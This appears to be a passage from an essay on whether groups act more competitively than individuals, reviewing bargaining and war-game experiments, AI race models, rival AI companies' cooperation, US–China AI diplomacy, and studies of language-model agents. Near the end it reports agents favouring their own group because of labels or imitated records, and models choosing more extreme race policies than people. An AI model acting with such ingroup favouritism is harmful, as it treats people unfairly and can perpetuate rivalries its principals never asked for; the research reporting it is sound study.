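War differs from the prisoner's dilemma because fighting uses up resources that both sides could have kept. Ke, Morath and Seelos (2023), in *Do groups fight more?*, included this loss in an experiment with 368 students in Wuhan. Each side first chose between a safe payment and a contest for a prize. If the two sides chose differently, a coin toss decided whether they fought.

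In a contest between two individuals, the winner received 200 tokens. Each player paid for effort, and the chance of winning equalled that player's share of total effort. A player who spends *x* against an opponent who spends *y* can expect to earn 200*x* ÷ (*x* + *y*) − *x* on average. If both choose the best reply to each other, each spends 50, wins half the time and earns an average of 100 − 50 = 50. The safe payment was 52, so two players who care only about money should choose peace.

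Each group had two people, who split the cost and the prize. Ke and colleagues adjusted the amounts so that each person's expected gain from fighting was the same in every condition. Group members first chose separately between peace and conflict, and a coin toss settled any disagreement. The table shows how often participants chose conflict.

| Participant | Opponent | Chose conflict |
|---|---|---|
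| Individual | Individual | 55% |
| Individual | Group | 42% |
| Group member | Individual | 71% |
| Group member, random partner | Group | 56% |
| Group member, could keep the same partner | Group | 63% |

Ke and colleagues found that groups facing groups were no more aggressive than individuals facing individuals, while groups facing a lone opponent were the most aggressive. Mifune and colleagues found the same pattern in their pre-emptive strike experiment. The result is less likely to be due to chance because it appeared in two different games, and Ke and colleagues had preregistered their study.

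They link the aggression towards lone opponents to overconfidence. Two people facing one may feel stronger, although the rules gave them no advantage. Fear of a stronger opponent is a poor explanation here because the safe payment was the cautious choice, although Mifune and colleagues had suggested that such groups were afraid. If overconfidence affects governments in the same way, a committee facing a single ruler could be more dangerous than two committees facing each other. However, governments have better information about a rival's strength than its number of leaders.

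Members who could keep their partners chose conflict more often than those whose partners changed at random. Real committees also last, and their members often choose whom to work with. But people who enjoyed fighting together may have chosen to stay together, so the difference doesn't show that familiarity makes people aggressive.

### Officials and their advisers

Experienced officials might not behave like the students in most of these experiments. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer combined 162 pairs of experimental results, each comparing political elites with the public, and found that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two make decisions.

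Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment on members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Costly signals affected members' judgements of an adversary's resolve, as they did the public's. How believable members found a signal varied more with their general attitudes to foreign policy than with their political or military experience. These results make it harder to dismiss the student experiments merely because of who took part. But the survey measured what politicians think individually, so it doesn't test the discontinuity effect, which concerns what changes when people decide together.

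Some evidence comes from records of 2,685 foreign-policy deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2024), Jost, Kertzer and colleagues used machine learning to estimate how hawkish, or inclined to favour force, each of the 1,134 participants was. Presidents were more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the discussion, even after the researchers accounted for the president's own views.

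A president who already leans towards force in a crisis may invite more hawks to the meeting, so the advisers may not have caused the whole difference. Still, the study suggests that a leader's advisers matter even when the leader has the final say. It also makes the distinction between a single ruler and a committee less clear, because a president surrounded by hawks may act more like a hawkish committee than like the same president alone.

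Time to think may also matter. *Shooting from the Hip*, by Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer, combined an experiment on time pressure with a survey, an analysis of texts by American officials in the Cold War and a case study of Ronald Reagan. It found that people favour retaliation and displays of firmness when they rely on intuition, and diplomacy when they think carefully. If a committee takes longer to decide than a ruler acting on impulse, the delay could prevent some conflicts even if its members are no more peaceful than the ruler. A single ruler who waits a day before deciding might gain the same benefit.

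### How a committee votes

A committee's decisions also depend on how many members must agree before it fights. *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games* (Jeongbin Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel, 2025) tested this with a game in which one country threatens another. The threatened side learned whether it was strong or weak, each with a 50% chance, and chose to fight or give in. If it chose to fight, the threatening side then had to fight or back down without knowing its opponent's strength. A strong side always does better by fighting, but a weak side that fights is bluffing and gains only if the other side backs down.

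Some participants played alone, while others played in teams of five whose members voted at the same time, without discussion. A team fought if at least three members voted to fight in some sessions, while in others one vote to fight was enough.

The voting rule made a large difference. If each member has a 30% chance of voting to fight, the team fights about 16% of the time under majority rule and about 83% of the time when one vote is enough. Members of weak teams were less likely to vote to fight when a single vote could commit the team, and in two of the four versions of the game their teams bluffed significantly less as a result. Teams deciding whether to call a bluff fought more often under the single-vote rule.

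Both kinds of team responded more strongly than individuals to what fighting would earn. According to the study's regression, when fighting and backing down had the same expected payoff, individuals fought about 51% of the time, majority-rule teams 44%, and teams that needed only one vote 82%. When fighting was worth 5 points more than backing down, individuals and majority-rule teams both fought about 68% of the time. When it was worth 5 points less, individuals fought 34% of the time and majority-rule teams 22%.

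Majority voting therefore made these teams better at avoiding unprofitable fights, which fits the view that groups reason more carefully about payoffs. But members could not talk and changed teams every round, so unlike members of a standing war cabinet, they had little opportunity to develop loyalty or press each other to be tough.

### Why peaceful committees would not refute the effect

Even strong evidence that collective leaderships start fewer wars would not refute the discontinuity effect. The experiments randomly assign people to decide alone or in a group, but governments are not formed at random. If violent and ambitious men tend to become sole rulers, those rulers could start more wars than committees do, even if each would have been more aggressive as a committee member.

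Giving each member a veto could also outweigh the effect. Suppose that a sole ruler would attack in 15% of crises, and that joining a committee raises each person's chance of favouring an attack to 50%, an increase about as large as the gap in the American prisoner's dilemma experiments. If three members judge independently and each can veto an attack, the committee would attack in 0.5³, or 12.5%, of crises. That is slightly less often than the sole ruler, even though each member is much more likely to favour an attack.

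But members of a real committee don't judge independently. They talk, and one supporter of an attack may win over the others, as a lone member who favored competing often did in Morgan and Tindale's groups. A veto protects against war only if a member with doubts is willing to use it in front of colleagues. And if the country is already fighting, or an attack will go ahead unless the committee stops it, requiring everyone's consent to change course can prolong the war or let the attack happen.

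Dispute records also omit much of what the experiments measure. A committee might cheat on a treaty, build up its weapons or refuse a fair bargain without threatening force, and none of that would count as starting a militarised dispute. A government can be willing to defect in a prisoner's dilemma and still be careful about war, especially if its members stand to lose their positions after a defeat.

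A closer test would follow one regime as its leader gains or loses control over his colleagues while its borders and rivals stay the same. This would remove many differences between countries, but leaders often tighten their control during a crisis, so the crisis could cause both the tighter control and any change in aggression. To measure the effect of deciding together, researchers would have to randomly assign experienced officials to act alone or in committees against the same opponent. They could then separately vary whether the committee had a veto and whether it could dismiss its leader, because the effects of these two powers are rarely separable in the records of real governments.

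## What the finding implies for rival committees that control powerful AI

A person who alone controls a powerful AI system could use it to spy on opponents or seize a government. Giving control to a committee might prevent such abuse, because anyone who wanted to do this would need the consent of others. But if groups treat each other worse than individuals do, the committee might also increase rivalry with whichever committee controls AI in another company or country.

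This argument is an extrapolation, because neither the psychology experiments nor the models of AI races test it directly. The experiments studied students playing for small sums, and the models usually treat each company or state as a single player.

Voting alone could produce both results. Suppose a committee of three decides by majority, and each member independently has a 10% chance of supporting an abuse of power. There is only about a 3% chance that at least two will support it. But if each member has a 60% chance of wanting to outdo a foreign rival, there is about a 65% chance that a majority will. Majority rule makes the committee less likely than a single member to act on a wish that few members share, and more likely to act on one that most share. The discontinuity effect would add to this by making each member more eager to compete.

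How much the finding matters for rival committees depends on the payoffs of their rivalry, on who really decides and whom they answer to, and on whether the two sides can expect to deal with each other again and can check what the other is doing.

### When an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

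Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so every team chooses that level of safety, or full safety if *μ* is at least *en*.

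The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two teams with *μ* = 1.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

A committee whose members badly want to beat the other side would act as if enmity were higher. If replacing a single leader with a committee raised *e* from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster in the top row would rise from zero to one half. Nobody has measured enmity in these units, so the size of this increase is only illustrative. If *μ* were 2 or more, meaning that a team gains little by cutting corners, two teams that knew neither their own capability nor the other's would choose full safety at either level of enmity, so a more competitive committee would do no harm.

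Even at high enmity, a selfish team in this race gives up more safety the more reckless it thinks its rival is, whereas a selfish player in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma competes whatever he expects the other player to do. With *e* and *μ* both at 1, a team in the top row does best by choosing a safety level of about 0.82 if it expects its rival to be fully safe, but 0.5 if it expects the rival to choose 0.5. A committee that distrusts outsiders could therefore do damage even if it isn't especially greedy.

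*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast companies develop AI. Each of three companies decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys what all three have at stake. In the main scenario, the racing companies get through the dangerous period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and doesn't offer them as estimates of the real danger.

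The companies race because each bears most of the losses from its own delay and gets little of the benefit. Gan measures the benefit by how much the delay lowers cumulative hazard, a running total of danger in which 1% is close to a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers this total by 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for later earnings. A racing company requires a reduction of about 8.3 points to wait another month. Of the difference, 0.5 points arise because the company counts only a third of the danger it creates, and 7.5 because a month's delay lets its rivals get ahead. A company that had pledged to follow the common pace would therefore gain by speeding up again, much like a player who defects against a cooperator.

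Since the contest accounts for most of the 8.3%, people who care more about winning should race harder, if they can. When Gan makes the contest twice as decisive, research reaches the model's upper limit and the chance of catastrophe rises from 75% to 81%. When the contest is half as decisive, the chance falls to 49%. So if companies already race almost as fast as possible, replacing each chief executive with a more competitive committee might barely raise the risk, while less competitive decision-makers could lower it a lot.

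Other assumptions remove the dilemma. If researchers learned nothing about safety during a delay, slowing down in Gan's model would only prolong the danger, and even the common rule would not require a slowdown. *To regulate or not*, a 2019 model of a race for AI supremacy, assumes that the risk falls only on developers who ignore safety procedures, so each has a reason to be careful whether or not it trusts the others.

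Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute that rivals face this dilemma. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) They accept that, under the assumptions of those who support racing, it is each side's best choice whatever the other does. But they argue that racing brings catastrophic risks, may have smaller benefits than supporters think, and makes opponents more likely to race. If they are right, a committee that reasons well about its own interests should hold back. A committee that mainly wants to win might still race, though in experiments by Wolf and colleagues, groups stopped being more competitive than individuals at Chicken when mutual competition left both sides with very little.

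### Who decides, and to whom they answer

In the laboratory, the gap in competitiveness between groups and individuals was largest when a rule bound group members to one joint choice. Many people who control AI don't decide that way. A chief executive may consult a board that rarely overrules him, and a president may listen to advisers and then do as he likes.

A committee can also have less power than its formal authority suggests. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, with a largely new board, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The board had the authority to dismiss him but depended on employees and investors who opposed the decision.

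Boards may become more involved. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. A board that oversees safety can block misuse without handling the company's dealings with rivals. If one person handled those dealings, the company might still keep much of its internal protection against misuse. But that person would still answer to a group, and in the experiments by Pinter and colleagues, leaders who answered to their groups competed more than individuals did.

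The effect of accountability depends on what the audience wants. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios's *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them as trying to convince Wall Street that they are growing fast while assuring governments that their models are safe. Investors who profit from a lead would push a board to compete, while regulators and insurers, who have to deal with accidents, would push it to compete less. A committee that answered to both sides might be less competitive than one that answered only to shareholders, but no experiment has tested groups that answer to two audiences with opposite wishes.

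### How many rounds remain

Repeated dealings discourage cheating only if the cheat still has something to lose. Suppose each side gets 60 if both cooperate and 40 if neither does, while a side that exploits a cooperator gets 80 and leaves the other with 20. A side that cheats therefore gains 20 once. If the other side then stops cooperating for good, the cheat loses 20 in every later round, so it comes out ahead only if the sides can expect, on average, less than one more round. A company that gained a permanent lead by cheating might never face that punishment.

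In Gan's scenario, AI speeds up AI research, so the second half of the progress takes only about 3 of the 18 months and carries three quarters of the danger. A committee that met monthly would then have about three meetings to notice that its rival had changed course, agree on a response and see whether it worked. Learning to cooperate would also be difficult, since Cooper and Kagel's teams mostly began cooperating when they met a new opponent, and the United States and China can't switch to new rivals.

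How a race begins may therefore strongly affect how it continues. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. People were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so and when they were falling behind, and less likely when they were ahead. Their first choices predicted their later ones. These patterns come from exploratory analyses and need confirmation, and the players were individuals rather than groups. But if committees start more competitively than individuals, as inexperienced teams did in the economists' experiments, similar reactions could keep a rivalry going after its original cause has gone.

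### Whether the sides can check on each other

In the table based on Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams with an enmity of 1 face a 50% chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability and 67% if everyone knows. A team that learns a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners on safety. This seems to be a reason not to let rivals inspect each other.

Gan describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) that suggests the opposite. Two firms choose how fast to advance over time, and hidden capabilities make a slow pace harder to sustain. Both models can be right because information serves a different purpose in each. Teams in the older model choose their safety once and have no agreement to enforce, so they use information about a rival only to decide how hard to race. Firms that are trying to go slowly together need to know whether the other has secretly gone ahead.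 Inspection should therefore help rivals who have already agreed on a limit, but may do harm if they haven't.

Publishing every research finding immediately would go further. In Gan's model, no company can then get ahead, so all slow to the common pace. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing promotes secrecy and makes it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. If so, committees that race because they distrust each other would also hide from each other the evidence that might reassure them.

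### An illustration with two committees

When an agreement needs both sides to cooperate, the relative gap between individuals and groups widens. In the equal-power game that Wildschut and Insko used, 57% of individuals and 31% of group members cooperated. If the two sides choose independently, the chance that both cooperate is the square of those figures, or about 32% for individuals and 10% for groups. The table gives rounded figures for all the outcomes.

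| Outcome | Two individuals | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 32% | 10% |
| Only one competes | 49% | 43% |
| Both compete | 18% | 48% |
| Average earnings of each side (per person) | 51 credits | 46 credits |

Mutual cooperation is less than a third as common between groups as between individuals, yet average earnings are only about 10% lower, because mutual competition still pays 40 credits in this game. If mutual competition led to a serious accident instead, the same choices would do far more harm.

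These figures are not a forecast of how AI committees would behave. Each condition had about 40 students, so the true chance of mutual cooperation could be between about 17% and 52% for individuals and between 3% and 21% for groups. Also, 31% is the rate at which individual members voted to cooperate, and the experimenters never combined those votes. A committee of three such members, voting independently under majority rule, would cooperate about 23% of the time, and two such committees would both cooperate about 5% of the time.

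Real rivals might cooperate with each other much more often than the students, who chose once and without talking to the other side. Companies and states watch and respond to each other for years, so their choices are not independent, and if each side tends to copy the other, both will cooperate more often than the squares suggest. The students in these two conditions also had equal power, whereas one AI developer is often ahead of another, and the gap between groups and individuals may be smaller when power is unequal.

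### Cooperation between rival companies

Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers, but on 5 December 2026 they published a joint statement. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) explained that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They also said they would keep their methods secret and strengthen the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

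The two companies had cooperated before. In the summer of 2025, each tested the other's public models for safety problems, as Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) describes. In August 2026, both joined more than 100 other companies in signing an open letter calling for collective action against AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

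These cases show that rival organisations can cooperate, but they provide little evidence about the discontinuity effect, because nobody knows what two companies each controlled by one person would have done. The companies also had only weak incentives to compete. Both rely on this cryptography and are hurrying to replace it in their own systems, so either would have endangered itself by publishing an attack. Neither had to give up a lead in AI to keep the secret. Both could also report to the same government, while rival states have no common authority above them.

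The companies did not agree to slow down. In their statement, they endorse cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, and they point out that not all laboratories are American. The two companies thus showed restraint toward each other while reminding readers of rivals elsewhere. That reminder is compatible with loyalty to a larger group, but it also accurately describes the competition they face.

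The White House Accord has the same limit. It commits its signatories to safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that it has no penalties and leaves them free to develop AI as fast as they like. In Gan's model, even if every company raised the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%, partly because the companies would respond by racing faster. If they also followed a common pace, the chance would be about 4%.

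### Dealings between the United States and China

The two governments have likewise cooperated most readily where they give up little. In September 2026 they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, in almost identical statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

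A warning about an accident does the sender little harm and could help the receiver a great deal, so this part of the relationship is at most a mild dilemma. But the warning channel may achieve little. A week after Bessent's speech, there was still no public explanation of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes's *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

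The governments have been less willing to give up an advantage. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When he met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed global rules on AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But new American restrictions on AI chip sales to China were already straining the improved relationship (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

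Trump and Xi embraced in Shenzhen and spoke warmly of each other, but they lead governments that obstruct each other's progress. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) reports that Trump praised his "very special relationship" with Xi. This contrast resembles the discontinuity effect, but it doesn't show that officials are more competitive than their leader, because a president can be friendly in person and still want to restrict chips. Trump and Xi also each act for a state, unlike the students who played for themselves.

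Self-interest could explain the sequence more simply, since two calculating individuals would also share warnings about accidents while protecting their lead in chips. Showing that committees made the rivalry worse would require comparing issues with similar payoffs, some of which leaders settled between themselves and some of which they left to committees.

### AI agents as delegates

Committees may eventually let AI agents negotiate for them. Some recent experiments with AI agents seem relevant, but they make different comparisons from the psychologists' experiments.

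In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) split eight agents, each running on a language model, into two groups with arbitrary names. Over ten rounds, each agent repeatedly divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen then tested how the agents shared points in single decisions, with and without group labels and a record of the earlier rounds. When the agents gave up nothing by sharing, many models strongly favoured their own group because of the label alone. When they could keep the points for themselves, the label's median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 among the twelve models that had shown it strongly.

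Seeing what others had done affected the agents more. On 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, the record of earlier rounds added about 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism when giving was costly. When Chen replaced the real record with invented ones, favouritism almost disappeared if the agents saw both groups treated equally, and it reversed if they saw their own group favour the other side. GPT-6 Astra usually split points evenly after real rounds, but it too responded strongly to an invented record of groups favouring themselves.

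These agents behaved as if they had learned an ingroup-favouring norm by imitation. An agent that learned about diplomacy from the records of a bitter rivalry might therefore continue the rivalry, even if nobody told it to be hostile. But each of Chen's agents decided alone, so the study doesn't compare groups with individuals. The agents also divided points among others or kept them, with no opponent who could exploit them, so the results can't show how much fear would add.

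*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares AI models with people in a simulated race between companies. In each round, unsafe development earns more whatever the rival does, but it adds to the risk that the company will lose everything at the end. Each company is again a single player, so the study can't test for a discontinuity effect. The study found that leading models followed more extreme policies than people did, and that people's choices varied more.

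If rivals delegated to copies of the same model, the copies' choices might not be independent. Suppose each copy cooperated 31% of the time, like the group members in the 2025 experiment, but both always made the same choice. Neither would exploit the other. They would both cooperate in 31% of cases, compared with 10% if they chose independently, and both compete in 69%, compared with 48%.
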